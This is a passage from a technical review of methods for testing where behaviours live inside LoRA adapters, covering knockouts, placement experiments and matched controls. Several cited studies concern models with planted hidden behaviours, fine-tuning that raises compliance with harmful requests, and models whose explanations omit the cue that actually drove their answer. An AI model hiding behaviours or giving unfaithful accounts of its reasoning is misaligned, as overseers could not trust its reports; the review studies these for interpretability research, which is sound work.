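Freezing everything after the module would also prevent compensation, but it would block most of the module's legitimate influence too, leaving only its direct effect on the output. A module in the middle of a network may work by supplying information to later layers, so freezing those layers could make an important module look useless. A researcher who freezes later layers should therefore report the ordinary knockout as well.

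Compensation can begin within a single layer. Removing an attention head changes the input to the MLP after it, and Khemais derives the size of this effect. Removing only the MLP creates no such problem within the layer. Across 39 combinations of removals in small transformers, a theory that ignored the interaction predicted the edited network less well as the interaction grew, with a rank correlation of −0.83. The first 14 combinations seemed to show an interaction size below which researchers could ignore the problem, but this cut-off disappeared in the other 25.

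### Activations unlike any seen in training

Partly disabling an adapter puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. The modules in layers 24 to 35 of an oracle were trained on activations produced with the full adapter active in the layers below, while the base model's weights were trained with no adapter at all. If the behaviour disappears after a knockout, the removed module may have carried it, or the later layers may be failing on unfamiliar input. A behaviour that becomes stronger after a knockout is ambiguous for the same reason.

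The problem is common in related methods. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) tested three popular ways of editing activations, and all three produced activations that differed from natural ones, even when the model's behaviour looked right. The paper measured the difference with the Earth Mover's Distance, roughly the least work needed to turn one cloud of points into another, and used the distance between two sets of natural activations as a baseline. The baseline matters because two natural samples never match perfectly.

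*reward-lens* (2026), a software library, includes a practical check. It estimates the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of each component's activations in normal runs, and flags an altered activation $a$ when

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)} > 2.$$

It then labels a flagged change harmless if its effect is under 10% of the original difference in the readout, and suspect otherwise. A flagging threshold of 2 would catch nearly every activation unless the component had only one or two dimensions, because an ordinary value of $D$ for normally distributed data in $d$ dimensions is about $\sqrt{d}$, or 64 for a vector with 4,096 entries. A threshold taken from held-out normal runs would be safer. The labelling step also treats a large effect as suspect, even though a module that mediates a behaviour should have a large effect.

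Other remedies change what replaces the removed component, and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews several. One uses the component's activations on other inputs, so each replacement is at least a value the component really takes. Optimal ablation chooses the replacement that distorts the model least. A third adds a training penalty that pulls altered activations towards natural ones, which reduces the overall divergence but does not target the harmful part. For an adapter, the closest equivalent to the first is to replace a module with the matching one from a second adapter, trained the same way on data without the behaviour.

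Replacing a module with a realistic alternative can disrupt a model more than removing it. *Beyond Importance* (2026) compared giving components the wrong content with setting them to zero, and found that the wrong content was sometimes much more disruptive. If a behaviour survives an ordinary knockout of a module but disappears when a module from another adapter takes its place, the new module is probably interfering with the behaviour, and the original may not have been mediating it.

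## What training an adapter in one place does and does not show

In many studies, researchers train several adapters, each confined to a few layers, and treat the layers that give the best result as the location of the behaviour, without ever switching off part of a finished adapter. Suppose someone trained a new activation oracle with modules only in layers 18 to 23, and it developed the same blind spot for *leaf*. This would show that modules in those layers can learn the blind spot, but not that it comes from those layers in Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles, which had modules in all 36 layers and could have learned it elsewhere.

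The two questions concern different weights. Let $\theta_F$ be the weights that training produces when every module is available, and $\theta_S$ the weights it produces when only the modules in $S$ are. Then

$$K(S) = Y(S;\theta_F) - Y(\varnothing), \qquad L(S) = Y(S;\theta_S) - Y(\varnothing).$$

$K(S)$ is the keep-only effect from the previous section, and $L(S)$ measures how well the behaviour can be learned in $S$ alone. $L(S)$ can be large while $K(S)$ is zero, because training with every module available may find a solution in other layers. If $K(S)$ is large, the weights kept in $S$ are also a solution for an adapter of the same rank confined to $S$, so a low $L(S)$ would mean that training in $S$ alone failed to find it.

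A behaviour can often be learned in many places. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes adapters that make a fine-tuned model report what it has learned. In a 40-layer model, a rank-one adapter in a single layer achieved 68.9% of the performance of a rank-16 adapter in all layers. Single-layer performance rose from the early to the middle layers and then fell. The best single layer is a sensible place to put a small adapter, but this result doesn't show how much each layer contributes when the adapter is trained in all of them.

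### Random and chosen entries

*Not How Many, But Which*, by Sehanobish and Lovering, studies placement at the level of single entries of the matrix $B$. They froze $A$ and trained only a fixed number of entries in $B$, chosen either at random or by a score. One score is the size of an entry's average gradient over a few examples, computed before training. It is high when different examples push the entry in the same direction. The table gives accuracy in per cent when this score is used to choose the entries.

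| Training and test | Model | Before training | Random entries | Chosen entries | Full LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.0 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 62.4 |
| Supervised, seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.9 | 71.1 | 71.4 | 71.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.5 | 9.8 | 64.2 | 62.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 79.3 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 87.6 |
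| Reinforcement learning, MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.6 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 50.8 |

In supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate given answers, random entries did almost as well as chosen ones. The best evidence comes from the smallest model, because full LoRA added only 0.6 points to the 7-billion-parameter model, which left little room for a difference. In reinforcement learning, where the model tries answers and training rewards the better ones, random entries added 0.3 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. For the smallest model, the same number of chosen entries, 10,000 out of about 20 million, did as well as the full adapter. For the 7-billion-parameter model, 50,000 chosen entries gained 5.9 of the 8.3 points the full adapter added. The contrast is weaker for models already trained to follow instructions, such as the Llama model in the last row.

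Sehanobish and Lovering explain the contrast by how gradients add up. With plain gradient descent, an entry's total change over $T$ steps is

$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_{t,i},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_{t,i}$ is the entry's gradient at step $t$. Gradients of the same sign accumulate, and gradients that keep changing sign mostly cancel. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths problems, the cosine similarity between gradients at different steps was 0.76 in supervised training and 0.04 in reinforcement learning. About 90% of the gradient signal survived accumulation in the first case and 28% in the second. A random set of entries can therefore learn from the steady supervised signal, whereas under reinforcement learning most entries wander without getting far. In a small artificial network with a signal concentrated in a few entries, choosing 2% of $B$ nearly matched full LoRA,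 while a random 50% barely helped.

On this account, the random entries failed because they received too little consistent signal, so they might still have been able to carry the behaviour. A failure to learn in one part of the network is therefore weak evidence that the part cannot carry the behaviour. The outcome also depends on the training method, so a placement result describes a combination of model, task and method. The accuracy figures for the two methods come from different tasks, although the gradient comparison uses the same task for both.

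The paper's knockout of high-scoring entries, mentioned in the first section, addresses the mediation question more directly because it starts from an adapter trained in full. Sehanobish and Lovering ranked the entries of $B$ by a related score, the average squared gradient, and compared zeroing them in that order with zeroing the same fractions in random order. Accuracy fell faster in the scored order in all four combinations of two models and two maths datasets, so a score computed before training predicted which entries the finished adapter relied on. But under reinforcement learning, the chosen entries changed 1.4 to 2.1 times as much as random ones. Zeroing equal numbers therefore probably removed more of the adapter in the scored order, which may explain some of the faster decline.

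### Locating a cause and choosing where to train

The layer where researchers find a cause may not be the best layer to train. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, studied a model that sometimes changes its yes-or-no answer about a chest X-ray when the wording of the question changes. They measured how much the margin, the log-probability of *yes* minus that of *no*, differed between two wordings. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many separate features, and found a feature at layer 17 that seemed to respond to wording.

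Sadanandan and Behzadan's causal test covered one pair of questions. "Is there pleural effusion?" gave a margin of 8.75, and "Is pleural fluid present?" gave −0.625. The feature was at 0 for the first wording and 268 for the second. Removing that difference raised the second margin to 2.0, recovering 28% of the gap, compared with an average of 8% for ten other features. However, those ten features had barely changed between the two wordings, so removing their differences was a much smaller intervention. The feature's meaning is also uncertain, because they link it to questions about whether a finding is present, yet it was at 0 for the first question, which is of that kind.

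They then trained adapters in layers 15 to 19, around the feature, and compared them with adapters placed elsewhere.

| Layers trained | Mean margin difference | Reduction | Reported parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.87 | – | 0 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.26 | 86% | 4.8 million |
| 15 to 19 | 0.38 | 80% | 4.4 million |
| 25 to 33 | 0.70 | 63% | 7.9 million |

The early layers gave the largest reduction, although Sadanandan and Behzadan give no interval for the six-point advantage over layers 15 to 19. This doesn't refute the layer-17 finding, because the patching experiment looked for the cause of the inconsistency in the original model, while the comparison of adapters tested where training can correct it. An adapter in layers 0 to 10 changes everything that layer 17 receives, so it may work by keeping the feature steady across wordings. Measuring the feature with the early adapter switched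 on would test this.

Researchers had already met this problem when editing facts stored in language models. Causal tracing locates a fact by corrupting the words that name its subject, then checking which restored activations bring back the right answer. Hase and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that causal tracing results barely predicted which layer's weights were best to edit.

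Localization can still sometimes help in deciding where to place an adapter. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* used path patching to choose 12 of a model's 36 layers for training. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 25.0% (4.10 points) lower than with 12 random layers, 12.4% lower than with the first 12 and 17.8% lower than with the last 12. This implies a perplexity of about 12.3 for the chosen layers, compared with 5.75 when all 36 were trained. The chosen layers were therefore better than the other sets of 12, but much of what the full adapter learned depended on training the remaining layers. Wang, He and Ling (2026), in *From Behavior to Geometry*, located new directions in the middle layers of models trained to tell word senses apart. An adapter concentrated in those layers improved results without a larger training budget, but it also varied the rank and adjusted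 the answer tokens, so the improvement can't be credited to placement alone.

### The capacity confound

A rank-$r$ module for a matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns has $r(d+k)$ trainable parameters. If the layers have the same shape and the adapter covers the same matrices in each, its total number of parameters is proportional to the rank times the number of layers. An adapter in 32 layers therefore has four times as many parameters as one of the same rank in eight layers, and could perform better for that reason alone.

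The parameter counts in the medical comparison need checking. The middle adapter has 4.4 million parameters across five layers, or about 0.88 million per layer, and the count for the nine late layers fits that rate. At the same rate, the eleven early layers should have about 9.6 million, twice the reported number. Either the early adapter used a different setup, such as half the rank, or the reported number is wrong and the early adapter had more than twice the capacity of the middle one. Capacity cannot explain the whole pattern, since the late adapter had more parameters than the middle one and did worse.

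Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, tried to remove the confound. They taught a 32-layer model five kinds of material, including invented facts and new words for familiar objects, with adapters in all layers or in eight early, middle or late ones. In the main experiment, every adapter had rank 8. In two controls, they matched the total rank across layers, first by raising the eight-layer adapters to rank 32 (8 × 32 = 32 × 8), then by lowering the full adapter to rank 2 (32 × 2 = 8 × 8). The table gives mean accuracy over three seeds, in per cent.

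| Measure and layers trained | Rank 8 throughout | Eight-layer rank raised to 32 | Full-adapter rank lowered to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling new facts, all layers | 89.6 | 88.3 | 87.2 |
| Recalling new facts, early layers | 32.4 | 35.3 | 35.2 |
| Recalling new facts, late layers | 52.1 | 50.1 | 50.9 |
| Not overapplying new words, all layers | 39.7 | 43.3 | 51.1 |
| Not overapplying new words, early layers | 68.0 | 58.7 | 46.4 |

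The results for facts hold up well. Quadrupling the parameters did not improve the late layers' results, and the full adapter lost little when cut to a quarter of its parameters, so spreading the update over more layers mattered independently of parameter count. For new words, the early layers' advantage over the full adapter shrank from 28.3 points to 15.4 in one control and reversed in the other. The early adapters had rank 8 and eight layers in both the first and last columns, yet their scores differ by 21.6 points. A difference that large between nominally identical setups makes the original advantage doubtful, and three seeds are too few to settle the question. Ramnauth and Scassellati say that the main patterns largely persist, but they explicitly reject inferring isolated modules from them.

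A study can also isolate the effect of layer choice by changing only the layers. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested a released introspection adapter on models with hidden behaviours, such as inserting French phrases after a cue. The adapter reported the French phrases on every test prompt when the model had been fine-tuned with rank 16, $\alpha = 32$ and all 40 layers, but on only 10% of prompts when it had been fine-tuned with rank 64, $\alpha = 256$ and layers 0 to 30. A natural explanation would be that the adapter reads the behaviour from layers 31 to 39, which the second recipe left out.

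Kutsyk and Zieliński retrained the second model with those layers included and kept the rank, $\alpha$ and data the same. The rate fell from 10% to 4%, so the missing layers were not the cause. For a model that switches entirely to French, the same change left the rate at zero. They attribute the difference in the first case to the rank and $\alpha$, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Without this control, the original comparison would have looked like good evidence about where in the model the behaviour is located.

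### When placement supports a mediation claim

Placement evidence is much stronger when it tests a prediction about how the model works. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) studies a model that loops through the same stack of layers several times. If the useful computation happens in the middle layers, an adapter placed after them should help only when another loop follows. An adapter at layer 20, which is past the middle layers, did nothing in a single loop but worked when another loop followed. When adapters were active only in the last of four loops, the model handled 2.6 lines of the task with the adapter at layer 20 and 21.6 with one at layer 6, compared with 2.5 for the unadapted model. The layer-20 adapter had learned the answer format, so training had not failed altogether. This is good evidence that the adapter's effect depends on the middle layers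 that run after it.

A claim about the adapter's own modules also needs interventions on an adapter trained everywhere. The prediction should come from those interventions, and extra capacity should not be able to explain the result. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) come closest to this in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They trained models to choose products and hotels for 100 fictional characters, each with hidden preferences, and then asked the models to state those preferences, which they had not been trained to do. At an early checkpoint of a 64-layer model, the model's choices correlated 0.82 with the hidden preferences, but its stated preferences correlated only 0.25 with its choices. At a later checkpoint, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

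Atkinson and colleagues then removed the adapter's layers progressively from each end. The later checkpoint responded to the removals five to six layers earlier than the first checkpoint. They inferred that a model can report its preferences only if it stores them early enough for its existing language machinery to use. They therefore predicted that confining adapters to early layers should help a 40-layer model that had failed to report accurately with adapters in every layer. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers produced markedly better reports than training later layers as well. Extra capacity cannot explain the improvement, because the adapters that did better were smaller.

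This supports a claim about the depth at which preferences need to be stored, but it doesn't identify which modules store them. The removals and the restricted training also used models of different sizes. In another experiment, Atkinson and colleagues trained small adapters for single characters on top of each checkpoint, ranked their modules by estimated importance for choosing, and kept only the top ones on while the model reported its preferences. They also did this in reverse. Adapters that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer modules to recover a given share of their effect, which suggests that choosing and reporting share modules. Randomly selected modules also recovered more in the accurate adapters, so part of the difference doesn't depend on which modules are selected. The random sets had the same number of modules as the ranked sets, but the size of their updates may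 have differed.

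## Norm-matched and other matched controls

A knockout can show that a module affects a behaviour, but a mediation claim also needs a matched control, to rule out that any equally large change in the same place would have done the same. The effect that counts is the difference:

$$\text{specificity} = \text{effect of the tested intervention} - \text{effect of its matched control}.$$

If knocking out a module lowers a score by 30 points and the control lowers it by 25, only 5 points can be credited to what the module learned.

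Many studies match the number of components but not their size. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) trained low-rank adapters so that a behaviour would depend on as few connections between attention heads and MLPs as possible, and then cut those connections. On a task of completing a sentence with the right name, median accuracy fell from 99% to 52%, where chance is 50%. Cutting the same number of random connections left it at 98%. On subject-verb agreement, accuracy fell from 74% to 22%, compared with 62% for random cuts. The damage therefore depends on which connections are cut, but the training procedure kept those with the largest estimated effects, and the random ones may have carried much weaker signals. Senthil Kumar also replaced the heads that feed the final output with other heads from the same layers. Median accuracy fell by 62 points, and 30 of 32 circuits did no better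 than chance. This control matches the layer and the type of component, but not the strength of the signal.

Size matters for adapters because LoRA training does not keep updates equal in size across layers, and because updates grow during training. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, a pilot with six adapters compared two training objectives, one that rewarded the more harmful of two answers and one that rewarded the less helpful. After equal numbers of training steps, the updates had the same sizes and differed only in shape and direction. A control adapter trained for fewer steps than the tested one would therefore be smaller as well as different in content.

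In the same study, models trained to prefer harmful answers complied with 26.6% of harmful requests on average, compared with 11.2% for models given ordinary fine-tuning. Compliance rose with the number of training steps, but so did the size of the updates, so the rise could have come from size alone. The control models, trained to prefer unhelpful answers, had updates of similar size and complied with 15.3% of harmful requests, with no clear trend over training. About 11 of the 15 extra percentage points therefore depended on the harmful objective, since about 4 appeared without it.

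### Two measures of an update's size

Write a module's update as $\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$. Its Frobenius norm is

$$\|\Delta W\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\Delta W_{ij}^2} = \sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Delta W^\top \Delta W)},$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A researcher can compute this from the adapter file without running the model. For the same reason, it says nothing about how often the model's activations point in the directions that the update responds to.

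Functional energy takes the inputs into account. It is the mean squared length of what the update adds to the matrix's output:

$$\mathcal{E}(\Delta W) = \mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta W x\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}(\Delta W\, S_x\, \Delta W^\top), \qquad S_x = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top].$$

Here $x$ is the matrix's input and $S_x$ is its uncentred second moment, the average of $xx^\top$ without subtracting the mean input. Subtracting the mean would ignore any constant shift the update adds for every input, and such a shift can also change behaviour.

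Suppose a trained module A and a random control B are both rank-one updates with a Frobenius norm of 2. Each responds to a single direction in the input, and the inputs have a mean square of 9 along A's direction and 1 along B's. The energy of A is $2^2 \times 9 = 36$ and the energy of B is $2^2 \times 1 = 4$, so matching their Frobenius norms compares the module with a control that has a ninth of its energy. To give B the same energy as A, a researcher has to multiply it by $\sqrt{36/4} = 3$, which raises its norm to 6.

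This is likely to happen with random controls. For a random update $R$ to a matrix with $k$ inputs, the expected energy is $\|R\|_F^2\,\mathrm{tr}(S_x)/k$, where $\mathrm{tr}(S_x)/k$ is the mean square of the inputs averaged over all directions. A trained update with the same norm has more energy than this whenever training has concentrated it on directions in which the inputs have an above-average mean square.

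The inputs used for $S_x$ should come from runs with the adapter on when the test is a knockout, and from runs of the base model when it is a keep-only test of one module.

In *Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains*, the choice of measure changed the conclusion. The paper proposes LoRA-Norm, which edits an adapter after training. Each update in the adapter has singular values, which give its strength along separate directions, and training tends to make a few of them dominate. LoRA-Norm makes the singular values more even while keeping their sum and the directions the same. Across 18 adapters, this raised the average score on the trained task from 68.0% to 72.1%.

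Spreading the strength also weakened the updates, cutting their functional energy to about a tenth of the original. To separate these two changes, the researchers multiplied each original update by a single number, which weakens it without spreading its strength. When they chose that number to match LoRA-Norm's Frobenius norm, LoRA-Norm scored 1.44 points higher than the controls (95% interval 0.35 to 2.44). But the controls, which are the equal-norm updates mentioned in the first section, had more functional energy, by a median factor of 2.88. When the researchers matched energy instead, LoRA-Norm scored 0.62 points lower (interval −1.64 to 0.25). Spreading the strength therefore had no clear advantage on the trained task once energy was matched, although the Frobenius control had suggested one. The researchers calculated energy from the base model's inputs, one module at a time, so matching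 it doesn't guarantee equal disturbances to the whole network.

### Four matched controls

Each of the controls in the table excludes a different rival explanation for a knockout result.

| Control | What it holds fixed | Explanation it can exclude | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off other modules of equal norm | Number, type and norm of the updates | Removing any learned update of this size has this effect | Layer, and whether the other modules carry the behaviour too |
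| Add a random update of equal norm | Place and norm | Any disturbance of this norm in this place has this effect | Singular values and energy |
| Add a random update with the same singular values | Place, norm and singular values | Any disturbance with this distribution of strengths has this effect | Energy |
| Switch off the same modules in an adapter trained on shuffled labels | Place, prompts and training procedure | Any adapter trained this way has this effect | Norm, energy and general damage from training |

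One control is to remove untested modules whose norms match those of the tested modules. The researcher computes every module's norm and, for each tested module, lists the untested modules of the same matrix type with a norm within, say, 10%. Each control set contains one randomly chosen match for each tested module, and drawing many such sets gives a range of control effects. If the only available match is too large, the researcher can remove part of it. For example, halving an update of norm 4 removes an update of norm 2.

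Relying on a single control component is risky because the result can depend on how the control is chosen. In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) used a layer from a frozen language model, with small trained parts around it, to control a simulated robot. Zeroing one attention head, chosen partly because it copies tokens in English text, cut the success rate from 63.3% to 10.0%. Zeroing a head in the same layer that does little copying cut it to 46.7%, so the drop from zeroing the chosen head was 3.2 times as large. The ratio was 2.8 when the control head was matched on the size of its activations, but only 1.2 when it was matched on the norm of its output projection.

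When Bektursun adjusted for output-projection norm across all 32 heads in the layer, the chosen head still ranked fourth by damage. This is evidence against reading the last figure as a sign that the head matters mainly because its output weights are large. The head used as the last control may itself matter for the task. The original control was also favourable, because zeroing it reduced performance by 16.7 points, compared with 25.9 for the average head. Against the average head, the ratio is about 2.1. The full set of 32 heads is a better basis for judgement than any one pairing.

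**A random update of equal norm.** The researcher fills two thin matrices of the module's shape and rank with random numbers, multiplies them, and rescales the product to the module's norm. How to use the result depends on the test. A knockout subtracts $\Delta W$ from the adapted weights, so its control should subtract the random update $R$ while leaving the module on. If $R$ *replaces* the module, the total change is $R - \Delta W$, and

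$$\|R-\Delta W\|_F^2 = \|R\|_F^2 + \|\Delta W\|_F^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R^\top \Delta W) \approx 2\|\Delta W\|_F^2,$$

because a random update is nearly at right angles to the trained one. That change is about 41% larger than the knockout, and it also includes the knockout. For a keep-only test, the control puts $R$ into the base model in the module's place.

A norm-matched control can show that an adapter's apparent success is noise. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained a small adapter to push a model's activations in a direction that would produce more correct answers. The adapter raised the reward during training, but on 12 held-out tasks it did no better than a push of the same size in a random direction.

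**A random update with the same singular values.** A product of two thin random matrices has nearly equal singular values, whereas those of a trained update are usually unequal. An update of norm 2 could have one singular value of 2 or sixteen of 0.5, and its strongest possible effect on any single input is four times larger in the first case. To match the singular values, the researcher writes the trained update as $\Delta W = U\Sigma V^\top$, keeps $\Sigma$, which contains them, and replaces the output directions $U$ and input directions $V$ with random ones.

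A control that changes only the update's output directions also matches its energy. If $Q$ is a random rotation, $\|Q\Delta W x\| = \|\Delta W x\|$ for every input $x$, so $Q\Delta W$ has the same norm, singular values and energy as $\Delta W$. A simple version randomly reorders the rows of the update and flips some of their signs. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera, 2026) uses such changes within attention heads to explain why adapters trained on different base models are nearly orthogonal. The paper's bound also indicates how little a scrambled copy would resemble the original. For adapters on the query and value projections of a model with 12 layers and 12 heads of width 64 per layer, the typical cosine similarity is at most about 0.007 if the heads have updates of equal size.

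In a **shuffled-label control**, the researcher trains a second adapter with the same prompts, starting values, number of steps and settings, but assigns the training targets to the prompts at random. The second adapter still learns the format of the answers and how common each target is, but not which target goes with which prompt. The researcher then knocks out the same modules in both adapters and compares the effects. Memorising arbitrary pairs may require larger updates than learning a rule, so it is worth measuring both adapters' norms and energies before treating them as matched.

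### Two experiments with shuffled adapters

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, trained an adapter to make a 4-billion-parameter model state how confident it is in its answers. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the share of correct answers determined the confidence it was trained to state, from 5% to 95%. A control adapter was trained the same way, but with the confidence targets shuffled across questions. Both adapters fitted their training data about equally well, reaching similar final losses.

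Cacioli then measured how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones on 1,000 new questions, using AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. It was 0.554 before training, 0.774 after training with the real targets and 0.501 after training with the shuffled ones. Learning to state a percentage in the right format cannot explain the improvement. The result is exploratory because Cacioli's preregistered version of the training had failed. That version left out questions the model usually got wrong, which removed nearly all the low-confidence examples.

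The control worked less well on MMLU, a multiple-choice test not used in training. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4% with the real targets and was 56.1% with the shuffled ones. But Cacioli's software could extract an answer from only 66 of the shuffled model's 498 responses, compared with 470 for the real-target model. The 56.1% is consistent with 37 correct answers out of those 66, so the two accuracy figures cover very different sets of questions. Shuffling the confidence targets also changed how the model wrote its answers, which may explain part of the difference in accuracy.

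Kirin trained an adapter on a model that runs the same stack of layers four times for each token. The training paired adding a fixed direction to the activations at layer 24 with correct answers, and subtracting it with wrong ones. A control adapter had the same training with the signs shuffled. On 90 new questions, adding the direction raised the success rate by 0.8 percentage points with the real adapter and lowered it by 1.1 points with the control. The difference was 1.9 points (interval −4.4 to 8.1), so there is no evidence that the training worked, although a gain of several points remains possible.

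The twin is more informative about side effects. The real adapter lowered ordinary accuracy by 9.4 points and the twin lowered it by 7.2, so most of the loss occurred without linking the direction to correctness. Without the twin, someone could have blamed the loss on that link. A study of modules faces the same problem, since switching off part of an adapter may improve a score only by undoing some of the general damage from training.

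Cacioli and Kirin compared whole adapters, so neither experiment locates a behaviour in particular modules. The experiments do show that a shuffled twin is practical to train, and that a researcher needs to check its output as well as its loss.

### Eftekharizadeh's evidence standard

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) sets out the most complete rules for matched controls among these studies. Eftekharizadeh investigated whether a language model explaining an answer it has already given draws on whatever caused the answer or makes up a plausible reason from the answer alone. The study looked at activations in ordinary models without adapters, but the problem of matching an intervention to its control is the same.

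To create a known cause for the models' answers, Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. When asked why they had chosen it, the models cited the expert in only 0.4% to 6.4% of cases. An explanation that leaves out the cue could still come from a computation that uses it, so Eftekharizadeh also examined the models' internal computations, comparing the original cue with one naming a different wrong option while keeping the answer to be explained the same.

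Researchers commonly offer three kinds of evidence that a model uses some piece of information. Eftekharizadeh gave each its own control.

| Evidence | Favourable result | Control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the cue's effect on the explanation | They recovered 2.42 times as much as random components on one set of questions | Random components of the same type from the same layers, tested on separate questions | The ratio fell to 1.85, below the required 2.0, and the effect was small compared with its spread |
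| Copying activations from the answering stage changes the explanation stage | The readout moved by 0.194 | Activations from a run with the other cue | The readout moved by 0.189 |
| A direction in the activations identifies which option the cue named | It explained 94% to 97% of the variance on new questions | A direction fitted to scrambled cue labels, and a random direction typical of the activations | No model of the original three passed |

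The copying experiment shows why a single effect size can mislead. Almost all of the change occurred regardless of which cue the copied activations came from. After Eftekharizadeh corrected for prompt length, the part that depended on the cue was −0.0017 (interval −0.041 to 0.022). An earlier version of the experiment had appeared to work because deleting the cue shifted the positions of all the later words.

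The main test was of directions. Eftekharizadeh estimated how each option's name in the cue changed the activations, and took the difference between two options' effects, scaled to length 1, as a direction $v$. One intervention erased the activation's component along $v$, and another replaced it with the value it would have under the other cue. Eftekharizadeh measured the resulting change in the model's next-word probabilities as a fraction of the change from switching the cue itself. For the control, Eftekharizadeh scrambled the option labels and repeated the fitting procedure.

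A result had to meet three conditions, all fixed before the final test. The 95% interval for the direction's effect $\theta$ had to exclude zero. The control's effect $\theta_0$ had to be reliably less than half as large, meaning that the upper end of the interval for

$$R = \frac{|\theta_0|}{|\theta|}$$

had to be below 0.50. The control's own interval also had to lie between −0.10 and 0.10. That last condition excluded nothing in practice, because the largest effect in the study was 0.0028 and a control 35 times as large could have met it.

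In Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the three original models, erasing or replacing the direction had no clear effect. In Qwen3-8B, replacing it had about 0.01% of the effect of a real change of cue. In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing it had an effect of 0.0028 (interval 0.0022 to 0.0035), clearly larger than the effect of the random direction in all three repetitions. Many studies would have stopped at that control, but the direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Kirin reports a similar pattern on a small sample. A direction separating right from wrong answers overlapped with the changes Kirin could make to the model slightly more than a random direction would (0.018 against 0.014), but less than directions fitted to shuffled labels (0.023). Fitting a direction to real activations can produce a larger result than a random direction does, even when the labels are meaningless.

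Eftekharizadeh also checked how much each intervention changed the activations. Erasing a unit direction $v$ removes only the component of an activation $h$ along $v$, which has size $|\langle h,v\rangle|$, so erasing two different unit directions can lead to edits of very different size. In Llama-3.2-3B, the median scrambled-label edit was 0.83 to 1.04 times the size of the real one, so a larger edit doesn't explain why the control did so well.

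The same check changed the interpretation of the result for a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B. Replacing the direction had an effect of 0.00047 (interval 0.00020 to 0.00075) and met all three conditions. But the real edit was nearly three times as large as the scrambled-label edit and about twelve times as large as the random one. If effects grow in proportion to the size of the edit, a scrambled direction that was equally effective per unit of change would have given $R \approx 0.37$, well under 0.50. The difference in size alone could therefore account for the pass. Switching the cue also changed both the option named and whether the expert agreed with the model's answer at the same time. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass along with both problems and does not change the rule afterwards.

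For adapters, the closest equivalent of the scrambled-label direction is a module from an adapter trained on shuffled labels. The check on edit sizes also applies to adapters. When a researcher switches off several modules, each knockout changes the inputs to later layers, so energies computed in advance may not match the actual disturbance. The researcher should record how much the residual stream changes just after the last edited layer, for both the test and the control. Eftekharizadeh's separation of generic and specific effects also applies to transplants, as in the earlier suggestion to use the *moon* oracle's modules for comparison.

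The practice of selecting first and testing afterwards also applies to adapters. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer by how well the cue could be read there on separate questions, not by where the intervention worked best. Choosing modules by their knockout effects and then reporting those same effects would exaggerate them, even with a good control. In Llama-3.2-1B, erasing the direction had a clear effect of 0.0018 on the questions used to choose the design, but −0.0006 on the final test, with an interval that included zero.

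The thresholds are less portable, because the limit of 0.50 on $R$ is a judgement about how much of an effect may be generic, and ±0.10 only makes sense for that readout. Eftekharizadeh's rule for failed tests is more widely useful. It treats a failure as meaning that the claim is "not established" for that intervention, place and readout, which doesn't show that the model doesn't use the information.

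### When a control matches too much

A control can also remove part of the effect a researcher wants to measure. Suppose two modules of equal norm each contribute 30 points to a behaviour and their effects add up. Using one as the control for the other gives a specificity of zero, although both mediate the behaviour. Using a random update that lowers the behaviour by 4 points would give a specificity of 26. Matching on norm makes this problem hard to avoid, since large modules may be large because they learned a lot of the behaviour. Bektursun's ratio of 1.2 could have arisen this way.

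A control adapter trained on shuffled labels can also share content with the adapter under study. Kawamoto and colleagues analyse a simplified model of LoRA training in which separate runs on the same base model and task all move against the same initial gradient, so their updates tend to point in similar directions whatever their random starting values. This result holds near the start of training and may not hold for finished adapters, but it suggests that a second run on the same task is a poor control because it will have learned much of the same content. An adapter trained on shuffled labels shares less, but its prompts, answer format and mix of labels are still the same. If the behaviour under study is the format itself, such as answering in capital letters, the control will show the full effect because shuffling leaves the format unchanged.

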